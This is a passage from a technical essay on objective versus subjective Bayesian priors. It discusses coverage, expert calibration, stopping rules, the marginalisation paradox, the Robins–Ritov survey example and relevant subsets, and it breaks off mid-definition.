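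The 3% in the play is a success rate over the quantities Pennypacker studied, whereas a matching prior offers 95% coverage at every possible value. By the averaging identity, van Nostrand's intervals would also have been right 95% of the time if his priors had matched the distribution of true values in the problems he met. The play therefore supports calibrated priors of any kind. It favours matching priors only for someone who cannot trust her own priors to fit the problems she will meet, and whether people can trust their priors in this way is partly a factual question.

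### A diagnostic test with small samples

Wasserman credits Berger with showing that good coverage is often easy to get. One example is the interval he gave the psychiatrist Mossman for the probability θ that a patient with a positive test has the disease. If p₀ is the proportion of patients with the disease, and p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of people with and without it who test positive, then

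θ = p₀p₁ / [p₀p₁ + (1 − p₀)p₂].

Berger compared that interval, which uses a Jeffreys prior for each proportion, with three classical ones. One uses a normal approximation for the log odds of θ, another (the delta method) uses a normal approximation for θ itself, and the third is a more elaborate procedure by Gart and Nam. The table gives the percentage of simulated data sets in which each nominal 95% interval missed θ on the left and on the right, with 20 people in each of the three samples. The ideal is 2.5% on each side.

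| True p₀, p₁, p₂ | Jeffreys prior | Log odds | Gart–Nam | Delta method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.75, 0.25 | 2.86, 2.71 | 1.53, 1.55 | 2.77, 2.57 | 2.68, 2.45 |
| 0.10, 0.90, 0.10 | 2.23, 2.47 | 0.17, 0.03 | 1.58, 2.14 | 0.83, 0.41 |
| 0.50, 0.90, 0.10 | 2.81, 2.40 | 0.04, 4.40 | 2.40, 2.12 | 1.25, 1.91 |

Berger concludes that the Jeffreys interval clearly does better than any of the others. It is certainly the most even across the three settings, and he reports that it is also shorter on average. But the delta method and the Gart–Nam procedure are both closer to the ideal in the first setting. In the third, Gart–Nam is about as good as the Jeffreys interval, and someone who insists on at least 95% coverage would prefer it because the Jeffreys interval falls slightly short. Mossman and Berger (2001), in *Intervals for Posttest Probabilities*, draw a more careful conclusion. All five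 methods they tried had appropriate coverage with more than 80 subjects and proportions not close to 0 or 1, and the Bayesian one did best otherwise.

The study shows that a default prior can give a non-specialist good intervals from small samples with very little work. It does not test Wasserman's choice between coverage and belief, because none of the intervals used an informed prior, although a psychiatrist usually knows something about how common a disorder is. Berger leaves this knowledge out because a subjective analysis would have to start afresh for every test and disease and would require much more training.

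### Goldstein's replies

Goldstein first asks why so many of Pennypacker's intervals were wrong. Perhaps the statistician was careless. If instead physics was mistaken in thousands of ways, it is odd that the mistakes made the priors wrong but not the likelihoods. A wrong likelihood would also have distorted the intervals from a matching prior.

A success rate of 3% does require the prior to be extraordinarily wrong. With the N(0, 1) prior used earlier and one observation of variance 1, only 3% of the intervals would be right if the true values had a standard deviation of about 74 around the prior mean, or if they all lay about 4.7 prior standard deviations away from it. So extreme a number makes the play more vivid than it should be. Still, the argument requires only a success rate well below 95%, and a prior whose standard deviation is three times too small gives 62%.

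Goldstein also denies that intervals should be judged by how often they contain the true value. He expects his own to be shorter and better centred than ones that ignore what he knows, and he thinks that ignoring it wastes part of the data on re-establishing what scientists have already discovered. The normal example partly supports him, because an expert whose prior is moderately too narrow can have worse coverage than someone who uses a flat prior but still estimate more accurately. If the true values have a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% intervals from the N(0, 1) prior contain the true value only 88% of the time, but the posterior mean has an average squared error of 0.81, against 1 for the estimate from a flat prior. The posterior mean remains more accurate until the true standard deviation reaches 1.73, where coverage is 83%.

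His third reply concerns a single decision. Suppose a careful Bayesian analysis suggests that a new drug is dangerous, because very similar drugs have had bad effects, while a frequentist test that ignores those drugs would pass it. Goldstein doubts that any regulator would license the drug on the grounds that judgements on unrelated drugs would balance out this likely mistake. He also would not give up his own most carefully considered judgement for the sake of an average over other people's problems.

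This seems right about the drug, but the prior information in the example consists of data on similar drugs. A frequentist could put those data into a larger model and keep the coverage guarantee. The case is harder when the prior information is somebody's opinion. Berger points out that most of the scientists involved in a drug trial work for the company that wants the licence, which is why regulators prefer methods that leave the scientists' opinions out. A regulator has to fix its rules before it knows whose opinions it will face, so it has reason to care about its error rate across drugs as well as about the drug under review.

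Goldstein accepts the choice Wasserman offers and picks the subjective analyses. He does not expect them to perform badly in the long run, and he wants statisticians to monitor whether they do better than the alternatives.

### How well calibrated experts are

The record of experts is not encouraging. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), O'Hagan reports that in studies where people gave 95% intervals, perhaps as few as 65% contained the true value. Some of his explanations excuse the subjects. For example, researchers may unconsciously pick quantities with surprising values, which a reasonable person will often get wrong. Other explanations suggest a real difficulty. O'Hagan asked people on a training course for an upper limit on the length of a taxi journey that would normally take 33 minutes. Their first answers averaged about 90 minutes, whether he asked for a limit they were 95%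 confident of or one they were "almost sure" of. The sample was small, but people asked for a 95% limit seem to simply give a value that feels very safe.

If errors are roughly normal, a hit rate of 65% means that the expert's standard deviation is about half what it should be. Combining such a prior with data partly corrects this. In the normal example, the resulting intervals are right 77% of the time with one observation and 91% of the time with ten. Both rates are far above Pennypacker's 3%, but 77% is well short of the 95% that the scientist promised.

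Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, have better data on professionals. They collected 49 studies, with 516 experts, on subjects from volcanoes to the effect of Brexit on food prices. Besides answering the questions of interest, each expert gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for calibration questions from the same field, whose answers were known or became known later. If an expert's percentiles are accurate, 5% of the answers should fall below the lowest, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the highest. A test at the 5% level rejected this for 383 of the 516 experts. It would reject only about 26 if all of them were well calibrated. Many experts answered only about ten calibration questions, so some of the 133 who passed may also have been poorly calibrated.

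However, most panels had one or two experts who passed, and this was not just luck. To see how much scores would vary by chance, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy score was higher than that of 95% of the shuffled panels, compared with the two or three studies expected by chance. They also weighted experts by their performance on some of the calibration questions and tested the weighted combination on the rest. In 42 studies it had a better overall score than an equally weighted combination. The performance-weighted combination was slightly less well calibrated but considerably more informative.

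These results are evidence against assuming that a careful expert's prior is calibrated, and they also show what a subjectivist can do about miscalibration. Van Nostrand could have asked Pennypacker a few dozen questions with known answers, and would surely have discovered the problem before the thousandth interval. The method works only if the calibration questions resemble the real ones. It can also make the prior harder to interpret as a belief, since O'Hagan remarks that a distribution formed by weighting several experts is clearly not the belief of any of them. The same objection applies to matching priors, so it is a weak one coming from a subjectivist who relies on expert panels.

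### Requiring both coherence and calibration

Draper thinks analysts should satisfy both standards. He compares a statistical consultant to a weather forecaster, who will not keep her job if she is regularly wrong about rain, even if her probabilities are consistent. But in his main example, a strongly informative prior gave the better prediction.

In 1992 a Scottish trial with 311 heart-attack patients found that a clot-dissolving drug, anistreplase, reduced deaths by 49%. Pocock and Spiegelhalter were sceptical because trials of chemically similar drugs had found much smaller effects. They used those trials to form a prior, combined it with the Scottish data, and predicted that later research would find a reduction of about 27% for this class of drugs. A review of the evidence in 2000 put the reduction at about 17%, which was 10 percentage points below their prediction and 32 points below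 the trial's own figure.

One case cannot establish a success rate, and comparing point estimates does not show whether the trial's interval missed the truth. The case also attracted attention because its result was so dramatic. Coverage of 95% holds over all trials, but the rate can be much lower among those people pick out for striking results. This supports Goldstein, because a doctor reading about a striking result wants to know how far to believe it.

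Draper argues that default priors predict well when future observations will be like past ones. Pocock and Spiegelhalter judged that the Scottish trial and later trials would differ, and that judgement was subjective. Draper therefore sees calibration as partly objective, because anyone can check how a method has performed so far, and partly subjective, because it takes judgement to say that it will go on performing as well. Gelman, in *Bayesian Statistical Pragmatism*, likewise calls calibration an objective process that needs some judgement in choosing the events to calibrate on. The choice can matter a great deal. A statistician whose intervals are right 99% of the time in five problems out of six, and 75% of the time in the sixth, has an overall rate of 95%, but that rate is no use to a client whose problems are always of the sixth kind.

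A forecaster can also be calibrated without being able to tell which days will be wet. Where it rains on 30% of days, one who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated. So is one who announces 60% on half the days and 0% on the others, provided it never rains on the 0% days. Her forecasts are much more useful, with an average squared error of 0.12 compared with 0.21. In *Does it Make Sense to be an "Objective Bayesian"?*, Fienberg (2006) draws on his work with Morris DeGroot to argue that calibration is not sufficient and not always even desirable. He recommends scoring rules that also reward sharp forecasts.

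Wasserman agrees that it would be good to use subjective knowledge without giving up long-run guarantees, and he describes a way to do it when testing many hypotheses. To keep the chance of any false rejection below 5% with ten hypotheses, the usual Bonferroni rule rejects those with a P-value under 0.005. A scientist can instead give each hypothesis a weight, with the weights averaging 1, and multiply each threshold by its weight. If she gives 5.5 to the hypothesis she most expects to reject and 0.5 to each of the others, the thresholds become 0.0275 and 0.0025. The ten thresholds still add up to 0.05, so the guarantee holds even if her hunch is wrong, though a wrong hunch reduces her power to detect real effects. Wasserman was working on a version for confidence intervals, which would answer much of Goldstein's complaint about wasted knowledge, but not his point about the single drug, where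 he wants the probability itself.

### What the word "objective" hides

Several commentators thought that Berger's choice of the name "objective" was itself harmful. O'Hagan called objective Bayesian methods a "dangerous heresy", language he admits is inflammatory. Kadane argues that an analyst who admits her model is personal takes responsibility for persuading readers that her assumptions are reasonable, whereas one who calls it objective is trying to make them agree without giving her reasons. Fienberg adds that the likelihood is as subjective as the prior and often matters more. When Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace studied who wrote the disputed *Federalist* papers, the posterior odds for several papers shifted when they changed the distribution they assumed for word counts.

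Goldstein illustrates the danger with a British court case in which a mother was wrongly jailed for murdering her two sons. A medical witness had testified that the chance of two cot deaths in such a family was one in 73 million. The figure apparently came from squaring the chance of one such death, about 1 in 8,500, which treats the two deaths as independent. The witness later said he had quoted the number as he would a radiologist's report. Goldstein fears that an "objective Bayes" analysis could contain essentially the same error in a form that is much harder to find. But the mistake was in the model, and a subjective prior would not have corrected it. The case is a good argument against presenting any statistical result as beyond question, whatever kind of prior it uses.

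Berger denies that subjective analyses are more open in practice. A proper elicitation takes long discussions between statistician and expert, and a published paper almost never has room to report them. Readers get a prior and a cursory explanation, neither of which they can check, so they have to trust the analyst. With a standard default prior, they can look up how it behaves. Berger also complains that people who call themselves subjectivists often use vague priors that specialists know to be terrible.

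Sweeting gives an example of such a prior behaving badly. Ten measurements lie between 529 and 535.3, and the analyst assumes they come from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. She gives the mean a normal prior centred at zero with variance 1,000, and the precision (one over the variance) a similarly vague gamma prior. The posterior mean of the unknown mean is then close to zero. Because the normal prior has thinner tails than the likelihood, the model fits better if the mean is near zero and the measurements are extremely variable. The data dominate only when the prior variance is above 10,000. At 5,000 the result is still wrong, but a standard sampling program started near the data would seem to have converged on a sensible answer.

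Kadane is right that an analyst should have to defend her assumptions, and Berger is right that a prior with a studied record is easier to defend than one chosen because it looked harmless. Neither point requires the word "objective". Kadane proposed "interpersonal" instead, which Berger said he quite liked, and Kass suggested "reference" or "pragmatic".

### Choosing the criterion

Even if everyone agreed to judge priors by performance, they would still have to decide which kind of performance counts. Sweeting observes that there are many criteria, that some depend on the model's parameterisation, and that a single criterion may have several solutions. He says the choice "quickly ceases to be purely objective". Kadane had criticised frequentist statistics for having many principles but none for choosing among them, and he thought objective Bayesians now had the same problem.

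Mossman's diagnostic problem shows how much the choice of prior can matter. Suppose that 2 of 20 patients have the disease, 18 of 20 people with it test positive, and none of 20 people without it do. The table gives the posterior mean of the false-positive rate p₂ under four priors, each of which either satisfies some reasonable criterion or is a common default. The last column gives the probability of disease after a positive test, calculated by putting the posterior means into the formula for θ.

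| Prior for each proportion | Reason for choosing it | False-positive rate | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Jeffreys prior | 2.4% | 83% |
| Beta(0.59, 0.59) | Predictive risk when some outcomes are rare | 2.8% | 81% |
| Beta(1, 1) | Uniform; minimax when errors near 0 and 1 count more | 4.5% | 75% |
| Beta(2.24, 2.24) | Minimax under squared error | 9.1% | 65% |

Coverage does not settle which prior to use either. Draper suspected that many other priors would have done as well as the Jeffreys prior in Berger's simulations, and Berger conceded that a uniform prior probably has good coverage in this problem too. Two priors with about equally good coverage thus give probabilities of 83% and 75% from the same data. With samples this small, a 95% interval would be much wider than that difference, so the choice of prior would seldom mislead a doctor who looked at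 the whole interval, though it might mislead one who quoted a single probability.

Berger argues in defence that the criteria usually lead to the same prior. He starts from the reference prior, considers the symmetries of the problem and studies how the resulting intervals perform, and he finds that one prior often emerges as the clear winner. This is true for the normal standard deviation, where the reference prior, the right-invariant prior and exact matching all lead to 1/σ, but it is less true of models with many parameters. Ghosh (2011), in *Rejoinder*, notes that reference priors have wide appeal but often depend on the order in which the analyst ranks the parameters. Kadane asked whether Berger's list of recommended priors rested on a principle or only on the preferences of those who drew it up. Berger replied to a similar complaint from Fienberg that he wants good methods for one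 situation after another, from which guidelines may later emerge, rather than one grand principle.

Sweeting argues that a sensible criterion for choosing priors should lead people to use a well-calibrated subjective prior whenever they have one. Scoring rules that reward honest forecasts pass this test, but matching the posterior mean to the maximum likelihood estimate fails because it gives no one a reason to use such a prior. Sweeting thinks that coverage passes in a sense, but a calibrated prior guarantees only coverage averaged over the problems one meets. The matching equations require coverage at every fixed θ, which would rule out the same prior. If the true values followed N(0, 1), a person who insisted on matching would discard a calibrated prior and accept intervals 41% longer.

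The purpose of an analysis can often settle which criterion to use. An engineer who needs a limit on a failure rate has reason to want accurate one-sided bounds, and an insurer who pays for total error has reason to want low total risk. The choice is hardest when an analyst publishes a posterior for others to use. Datta and Liseo (2015), in *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun*, describe such a case, where researchers with different goals share one model and cannot single out one parameter of interest. They say that the most popular approaches then either fail or, like the reference prior method, cannot be applied.

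## Objections from coherence and the likelihood principle

Suppose a scientist observes three successes in 12 trials. She may have planned to run 12 trials, or she may have planned to stop at the third success. If p is the success probability, the result has probability 220p³(1 − p)⁹ under the first plan and 55p³(1 − p)⁹ under the second, where the last trial has to be a success and fewer orders are possible. The constants 220 and 55 cancel in Bayes' theorem, so anyone who chose a prior for p before hearing about the plan reaches the same posterior in both cases. The Jeffreys prior depends on the plan, so a statistician who uses it reaches a different posterior in each case.

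### The stopping rule

According to the likelihood principle, two data sets with proportional likelihood functions support the same conclusions about the parameter. Frequentist methods violate this principle. The P-value for testing p = 1/2 against smaller values is 7.3% under the first plan and 3.3% under the second, because a P-value counts results that the scientist could have got but didn't. Many Bayesians see avoiding such calculations as a main advantage of their approach.

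Sun and Berger (2008), in *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation*, explain why the Jeffreys prior depends on the plan for stopping the experiment. When the number of trials depends on the results, the Fisher information is the information in one trial multiplied by the expected number of trials. If the scientist waits for r successes, and each trial succeeds with probability p, she expects to need r/p trials. The information is then r/(p²(1 − p)), and the Jeffreys prior is proportional to 1/(p√(1 − p)). This prior puts more weight on small values of p than the Jeffreys prior for a fixed number of trials, because the experiment is expected to be longer and more informative when p is small.

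| Plan | Posterior | Mean of p | Probability that p exceeds 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 trials | Beta(3.5, 9.5) | 0.269 | 3.9% |
| Stop at third success | Beta(3, 9.5) | 0.240 | 2.5% |

Matching priors also change with the sampling plan. If an investigator samples normal data until the sample size exceeds some large multiple of the sample standard deviation, Sun and Berger's matching prior is 1/√σ instead of 1/σ.

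Berger accepts violations of the likelihood principle as a consequence of objectivity, which he defines relative to a model. He adds that in practice the violations are "extremely minor", with different models giving virtually the same answers. Kadane, who holds that a method that violates the principle is not Bayesian at all, replied, "I wonder what analysis supports that claim". In his 2006 rejoinder, Berger answers Kadane on other points but does not supply the analysis.

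Changing the sampling plan multiplies the Jeffreys prior by the square root of the expected number of trials. A smooth factor like this shifts the posterior mean by about the posterior variance times the slope of the factor's logarithm, here −(1 − p)/(2n). With p near 0.25 and 12 trials, the predicted shift is 0.031 downward, close to the actual 0.029, which is a quarter of the posterior standard deviation. With 30 successes in 120 trials, the shift is 0.003, or 8% of the standard deviation. Berger's claim is therefore reasonable for samples of moderate size, but weakest for small samples, where default priors matter most.

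Even a modest shift can change a tail probability enough to affect a decision. Sun and Berger consider a process that accumulates evidence continuously, with constant drift and variance 1 per unit of time, and stops on reaching either of two boundaries. If the boundaries are −2 and 2 and the process reaches 2 at time 1, the flat prior, which is the Jeffreys prior for an experiment of fixed length, gives a 2.3% probability that the drift is negative. The Jeffreys prior for this stopping rule gives 3.8%. With zero drift, the process would reach the upper boundary by time 1 about 4.6% of the time, so the prior that accounts for the stopping rule gives a probability closer to the frequentist one.

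Statisticians disagree about whether a prior should depend on the plan for when to stop sampling. A scientist's private plan is no evidence about p, and it seems odd that two people with the same 12 results should reach different conclusions because of what they would have done with other results. But if an investigator samples from N(θ, 1) until the flat-prior 95% interval excludes zero, she will eventually stop with probability 1 even if θ is zero, so the interval's coverage at θ = 0 is zero.

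A proper prior gives some protection, because 95% intervals based on it have 95% coverage on average over that prior under any stopping rule. But this guarantee is only as reliable as the prior. Ritov, Bickel and colleagues (2012), in *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models*, describe an example with many normal means in which, for any given prior, they can construct a stopping rule that makes the Bayesian estimates substantially biased. Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, is surprised that some reformers recommend Bayesian methods as a cure for the replication crisis. He argues that if scientists go wrong by ignoring the effect of flexible stopping, a method that deliberately ignores it cannot be the cure. His argument has force for a reader who has no particular reason to trust the prior.

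### Betting against a posterior

Statisticians have extended de Finetti's betting test of coherence to posteriors. A statistician sees the data and announces her probabilities, and a bettor who has seen the same data chooses which bets to take at those odds. She fails the test if the bettor can expect to gain whatever the true parameter is.

With one observation x from N(θ, 1) and a flat prior, the statistician always gives probability 1/2 to the statement that θ lies below x, which is true in half of all samples. But the bettor can bet that θ is below x whenever x is positive, and above x whenever x is negative. She then wins whenever θ and zero are on the same side of x, which happens more than half the time at every θ. She wins all of her even-money bets if θ is 0, 66% if θ is 1 or −1, 52% if it is 2 or −2, and 50.1% if it is 3 or −3. Any other fixed number in place of zero would also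 give her an advantage at every θ.

In 1979, G. K. Robinson classified betting strategies by how serious a criticism of the statistician each one supports. In the mildest kind, the bettor's expected gain is never negative and is positive for some θ. In a more serious kind, which includes the "relevant subsets" of frequentist theory, her expected gain is at least a fixed positive fraction of her expected stake. In the most serious kind, her expected gain is at least some fixed positive amount at every θ. The strategy for the normal mean belongs to the mildest kind, because its expected gain shrinks towards zero as θ moves away from the chosen number.

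David Heath and William Sudderth had shown a year earlier that, under technical conditions, a posterior avoids the worst kind of incoherence exactly when it comes from a finitely additive prior with total mass 1. Finite additivity means that probabilities must add up over any finite number of mutually exclusive events but need not do so over infinitely many. Such a prior can spread its mass evenly over the whole line by giving every bounded interval probability zero. The flat-prior posterior for a normal mean therefore passes their test, although no ordinary probability distribution is flat over the line.

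In 1976, Mervyn Stone published an example of a flat prior that leads to incoherent betting odds. The example uses a record of moves north, south, east and west, in which a move that reverses the last one on the record erases it instead of being added. Let θ be the current record and x the record after one more move, chosen at random from the four directions. Unless x is empty, four values of θ could have led to it. One is shorter than x, and the other three are longer, each ending in a move that the new one erased. Each gives x probability 1/4, so a flat prior over all records gives a posterior probability of 3/4 that the last move shortened the record. But a random move shortens any given record with probability at most 1/4. Someone who bets against shortening at the posterior odds can therefore expect to gain at least half the prize on every round.

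Berger uses the normal example to argue that betting coherence is too strong a requirement for communicating information. He says that almost any objective approach would give θ < x a probability of 1/2. He seems right about the normal mean. To deny the bettor any advantage, the statistician would need a proper prior, which has to favour some part of the line. With a N(0, 100) prior and x = 3, she would give θ < x a probability of 51.2%, and the extra 1.2 points would come entirely from where she had centred the prior.

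The reply fails for Stone's example. A report that gives 75% probability to something that happens at most 25% of the time misinforms its readers whether or not anyone bets. But a statistician who checked coverage would have rejected this prior too. Berger himself recommends right-invariant priors only for problems with a kind of symmetry called amenable, which the moves in Stone's example lack.

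Kadane values the betting argument because it explains why probabilities should obey the usual axioms. If Berger sets betting aside in his reply, he needs another reason for the axioms.

### The marginalisation paradox

Philip Dawid, Mervyn Stone and James Zidek described another kind of inconsistency in 1973. *The marginalization paradox and the formal Bayes' law* (2007) gives its general form. One Bayesian analyses the full data and finds that the posterior for the parameter of interest depends only on a single statistic z. A second Bayesian notices that the distribution of z depends only on that parameter, so she analyses z alone. If the first Bayesian's prior is proper, there is always a prior that gives her the same posterior, but if it is improper, there may be none.

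*On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (2017) gives a simple case, from a 1972 paper by Stone and Dawid. Let x and y be exponential waiting times with rates θφ and φ, and suppose we want the ratio of the rates, θ. The prior is π(θ), which is proper, times a flat prior on φ. Integrating φ out of the full posterior gives

θπ(θ)/(θ + z)³, where z = y/x.

The density of z is θ/(θ + z)², so the second Bayesian's posterior is proportional to θπ(θ)/(θ + z)². Suppose θ is either 1 or 4, with equal prior probabilities, and z = 1. The first Bayesian then gives θ = 4 a probability of 20%, and the second gives it 39%. The second cannot reach the first's answer by changing her prior, because a prior cannot depend on the data, and she would have to multiply her prior odds on θ = 4 by 0.4 when z = 1 but by 0.79 when z = 10.

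The mistake is to infer from "the posterior depends only on z" that "this is the posterior given z". *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* shows that for improper distributions this inference is valid only under a further condition, which fails here. Once x is discarded, every range of z has infinite mass, so one cannot condition on z. *Statistics with improper posteriors* (2018) draws the lesson that one cannot manipulate improper distributions as though they obeyed all the rules for proper ones.

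Cutting φ off at a large value K makes the prior proper and the two analyses consistent, but it does not justify the first Bayesian's flat-prior answer. Her posterior then depends on x as well as z, and the data sets for which the flat-prior formula is inaccurate do not become rarer as K increases. In this example, replacing the flat prior on φ with 1/φ solves the problem by making the two answers agree.

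The correlation ρ of two normal variables is a harder case, because the prior with the best coverage produces the paradox. Under the right-invariant prior 1/[σ₁²(1 − ρ²)], the posterior for ρ depends only on the sample correlation r, whose distribution depends only on ρ. But David Brillinger proved in 1962 that no prior on ρ alone, combined with the density of r, gives this posterior, which was then known only as Fisher's fiducial distribution. Berger and Sun relate that Seymour Geisser and Jerome Cornfield had concluded it was probably not a Bayesian posterior, but it is one, though only if the analysis starts from all five parameters.

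Three pairs of observations are enough to show that no prior on ρ produces the right-invariant posterior. If one did, dividing that posterior by the likelihood of r would give the same prior for every r. At r = 0, the division gives 1/(1 − ρ²), so this is the only candidate. But at r = 0.8, the candidate prior gives a 16.1% probability that ρ is negative, while the right-invariant posterior gives 20.5%. The second figure equals the probability that r is at least 0.8 when ρ is zero, as expected from a posterior with exact coverage.

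The candidate prior is the factor in ρ of the reference prior, 1/[σ₁σ₂(1 − ρ²)]. Using the reference prior therefore avoids the paradox but loses exact coverage. With three pairs and a true correlation of zero, the lower 5% bound lies above the true value in 7.6% of samples, rather than 5%. Berger and Sun report the same trade-off for μ/σ, where the exactly matching prior also produces the paradox.

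Which to prefer depends on what the posterior is for. A confidence interval for ρ is no worse if a second Bayesian who sees only r cannot reproduce it. But a person who reports 20.5% as her degree of belief has to explain why she would believe something else if she had been told only r, even though her answer depends on the data only through r. Jaynes argued with Dawid, Stone and Zidek for years over what the paradox implies, and *The marginalization paradox does not imply inconsistency for improper priors* defends improper priors against the most serious charge, that they are inconsistent.

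### Whether elicited priors are coherent

Berger replies that working subjectivists are incoherent too, because they get only part of a prior from an expert and fill in the rest by convention. He says nobody can achieve full coherence except in trivial ways, such as always estimating a positive quantity as 17.35426. Bayarri and Berger point out that even for a single normal mean, a complete prior requires infinitely many judgements, such as the probability that the mean lies below r for every rational number r.

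The part of the prior supplied by convention can greatly affect the posterior. Suppose an expert says that her median for θ is 0 and her quartiles are −1 and 1. A normal prior with standard deviation 1.48 fits these statements exactly, and so does a Cauchy prior, which has much heavier tails. A measurement of 6 with standard error 1 then gives a posterior mean of 4.1 under the normal prior and 5.6 under the Cauchy. The expert did not choose between the two priors, but their posterior means differ by about one and a half standard errors, which is far more than the effect of the stopping rule on the posterior for p.

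Berger adds that the way an expert is questioned affects the resulting prior. A scientist who gives quantiles for θ will almost certainly end up with a different prior from one who predicts the data and works backwards. Berger imagines an expert with three hours to spare for the correlation problem. The analyst could spend them on all five parameters, or could model r alone and spend them all on ρ. The two analyses would almost certainly disagree, which he calls a practical marginalisation paradox.

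One way to stay coherent when an expert's statements fit many priors is robust Bayesian analysis, which uses all of those priors and reports the resulting range of posteriors. Berger finds the case for it compelling in principle, but in practice the ranges are often too wide to be useful, and narrowing them requires ruling out unreasonable priors, which is computationally difficult.

The counter-charge succeeds against anyone who rejects default priors merely because they are incoherent, since that person's own analyses will be incoherent too. But it doesn't show that aiming for coherence is worthless. When the analyst with three hours gets different answers from her two routes, she learns that at least one of them misstates what the expert thinks, and she can ask more questions. The two Jeffreys posteriors for the 12 trials also differ, but asking more questions about p would not reconcile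 them.

### When the likelihood leaves out the sampling design

James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov published an example in 1997 in which following the likelihood principle can ruin an estimate. Ritov, Bickel and colleagues illustrate it with a survey of students. The university knows a great deal about each student, summarised by X, and includes the student in the survey with probability g(X). The university chose g, so g is known. The statistician wants to estimate θ, the proportion of all students who are firstborn. Let Y be 1 for a firstborn student and 0 otherwise, let R be 1 if the survey includes the student and 0 otherwise, and let β(X) be the unknown probability that Y = 1 given X. R and Y are independent given X.

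A simple frequentist estimate, named after Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson, is the average of RY/g(X). It counts each firstborn respondent more heavily the less likely she was to be included. Its expected value is

E[g(X)β(X)/g(X)] = E[β(X)] = θ,

whatever the function β is. If g never falls below some positive number, the error shrinks like 1/√n.

In the likelihood, by contrast, g appears only in a factor that does not involve β. If the prior for β does not depend on g, the factor cancels, and the posterior is the same whether or not the statistician knows g. Losing the information in g is serious, because without it nobody can estimate θ reliably unless β or g is smooth. Ritov and colleagues prove this by dividing the range of X into far more cells than there are students in the sample. In one half of each cell g is 3/4, and in the other half 1/4, with the order varying irregularly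 from cell to cell. If β is 5/8 everywhere, θ is 5/8, but if β equals g, θ is 1/2. In both cases half the students respond, and 5/8 of the respondents are firstborn. Since almost no cell contains two students, the data look the same.

The table gives typical results for 10,000 students. The Bayesian results come from treating the values of β in different cells as independent draws from a distribution with an unknown mean.

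| | β = 5/8 everywhere | β = g |
|---|---|---|
| True θ | 0.625 | 0.500 |
| Posterior mean and 95% margin, ignoring g | 0.625 ± 0.013 | 0.625 ± 0.013 |
| Horvitz–Thompson estimate and 95% margin | 0.625 ± 0.022 | 0.500 ± 0.017 |

The Bayesian interval is shorter in both cases, but in the second it misses the true value by about 18 standard errors. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) reports that Robins and Larry Wasserman concluded in 2000 that the likelihood principle and frequentist performance can conflict severely.

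The example is a worst case, in which β and g become rougher as the sample grows. If β is smooth enough, a Bayesian can estimate it well and do better than the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. But a similar problem can arise with real data. Twenty yes-or-no facts about each student make about a million cells, and the statistician may have little reason to assume that similar students have similar values of β. *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (2021) applies the argument to medicine. In a randomised trial the experimenters set the probability of treatment themselves, and Robins and Ritov showed that knowing this probability makes a valid confidence interval possible.

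Bayesians have replied in several ways. The economist Chris Sims wrote a paper on the example, and *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner* (2012) responds to it. Another approach is to build g into the prior. Ritov and colleagues use a prior in which the log odds of β in each cell are centred on τ/g, with τ unknown. Estimating τ then leads almost exactly to the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. Like a matching prior, though, this prior suits only the quantity it was designed for. Ritov and colleagues point out that it gives inconsistent estimates of other quantities, such as the proportion of firstborns among students with a high chance of inclusion.

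A more ambitious reply is that the prior in the table was a poor statement of belief. *In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior* (Linero, 2021) examines what such priors imply about selection bias, the difference between respondents and the whole population. If there are a million cells and the values of β vary independently with standard deviation 0.3, the implied prior for the selection bias is centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 0.00015. In the second case above, the actual bias is 0.125. Few people who seemed to be assuming nothing about selection would knowingly accept such an extreme opinion. Linero shows how to build models that express more sensible beliefs about selection bias. *On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022) also argues that a committed subjective Bayesian can solve the problem.

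Independence has the same effect in problems without a sampling design. Suppose there are 10,000 means, each either 0.1 or −0.1, and one observation with variance 1 on each. A prior that makes the signs independent and equally likely implies that the sum of the means is almost certainly between −30 and 30. If every mean is 0.1, the sum is 1,000. The sum of the observations will be within about 200 of that, but the posterior mean of the sum will be close to 10. Giving the means a common unknown average would fix this case, but not one in which the signs follow a pattern the analyst has not thought of. Ritov and colleagues prove that in a model of this kind with infinitely many means, any single prior that respects the known limits on the means will do badly for some weighted sum of them.

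Linero's reply can be fully coherent, unlike a prior that changes with the stopping rule. Someone may suspect that the survey's designer used information related to the answers. Her joint prior then makes β and g dependent, and she conditions on g when she learns it. The plan to stop at the third success gave her no such information about p.

But this depends on her having the suspicion. In the student survey, Ritov and colleagues say, a statistician who had settled her beliefs about birth order would have no reason to change them after seeing the sampling probabilities. In Ritov's similar hospital example, the analyst sincerely believes that any relation between a hospital's size and its quality of care is negligible. If such a person is wrong, her posterior may be tightly concentrated far from the truth. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate protects her against a relation she does not believe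 exists, but it gives a wider interval when she is right.

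## Limits of coverage and the frequentist objections

A confidence interval can have exactly its stated coverage even when the observed data show that the stated level is wrong for that sample. Suppose an investigator takes two independent observations from the uniform distribution between θ − ½ and θ + ½. Each is equally likely to fall on either side of θ, so the interval between them contains θ half the time, whatever θ is, and is an exact 50% confidence interval. But every observation lies within ½ of θ, so if the two are more than ½ apart, they must lie on opposite sides of θ, and the interval is certain to contain it.

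### Coverage within subsets of the data

Let r be the distance between the two observations. Among samples with the same r, the midpoint is uniformly distributed within (1 − r)/2 of θ, and the interval contains θ when the midpoint is within r/2 of it. Coverage among these samples is therefore r/(1 − r) when r is at most ½, and 100% when r is larger. It is 11% at r = 0.1 and 33% at r = 0.25. The interval always contains θ in the quarter of samples where r exceeds ½ and contains it a third of the time in the other three quarters, so overall coverage is 50%.

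Robert Buehler defined this kind of fault in 1959. A set C of possible data is a relevant subset for an interval A(X) with stated level γ if, for some positive ε,

P(A(X) contains θ | X in C, θ) ≥ γ + ε for every θ,

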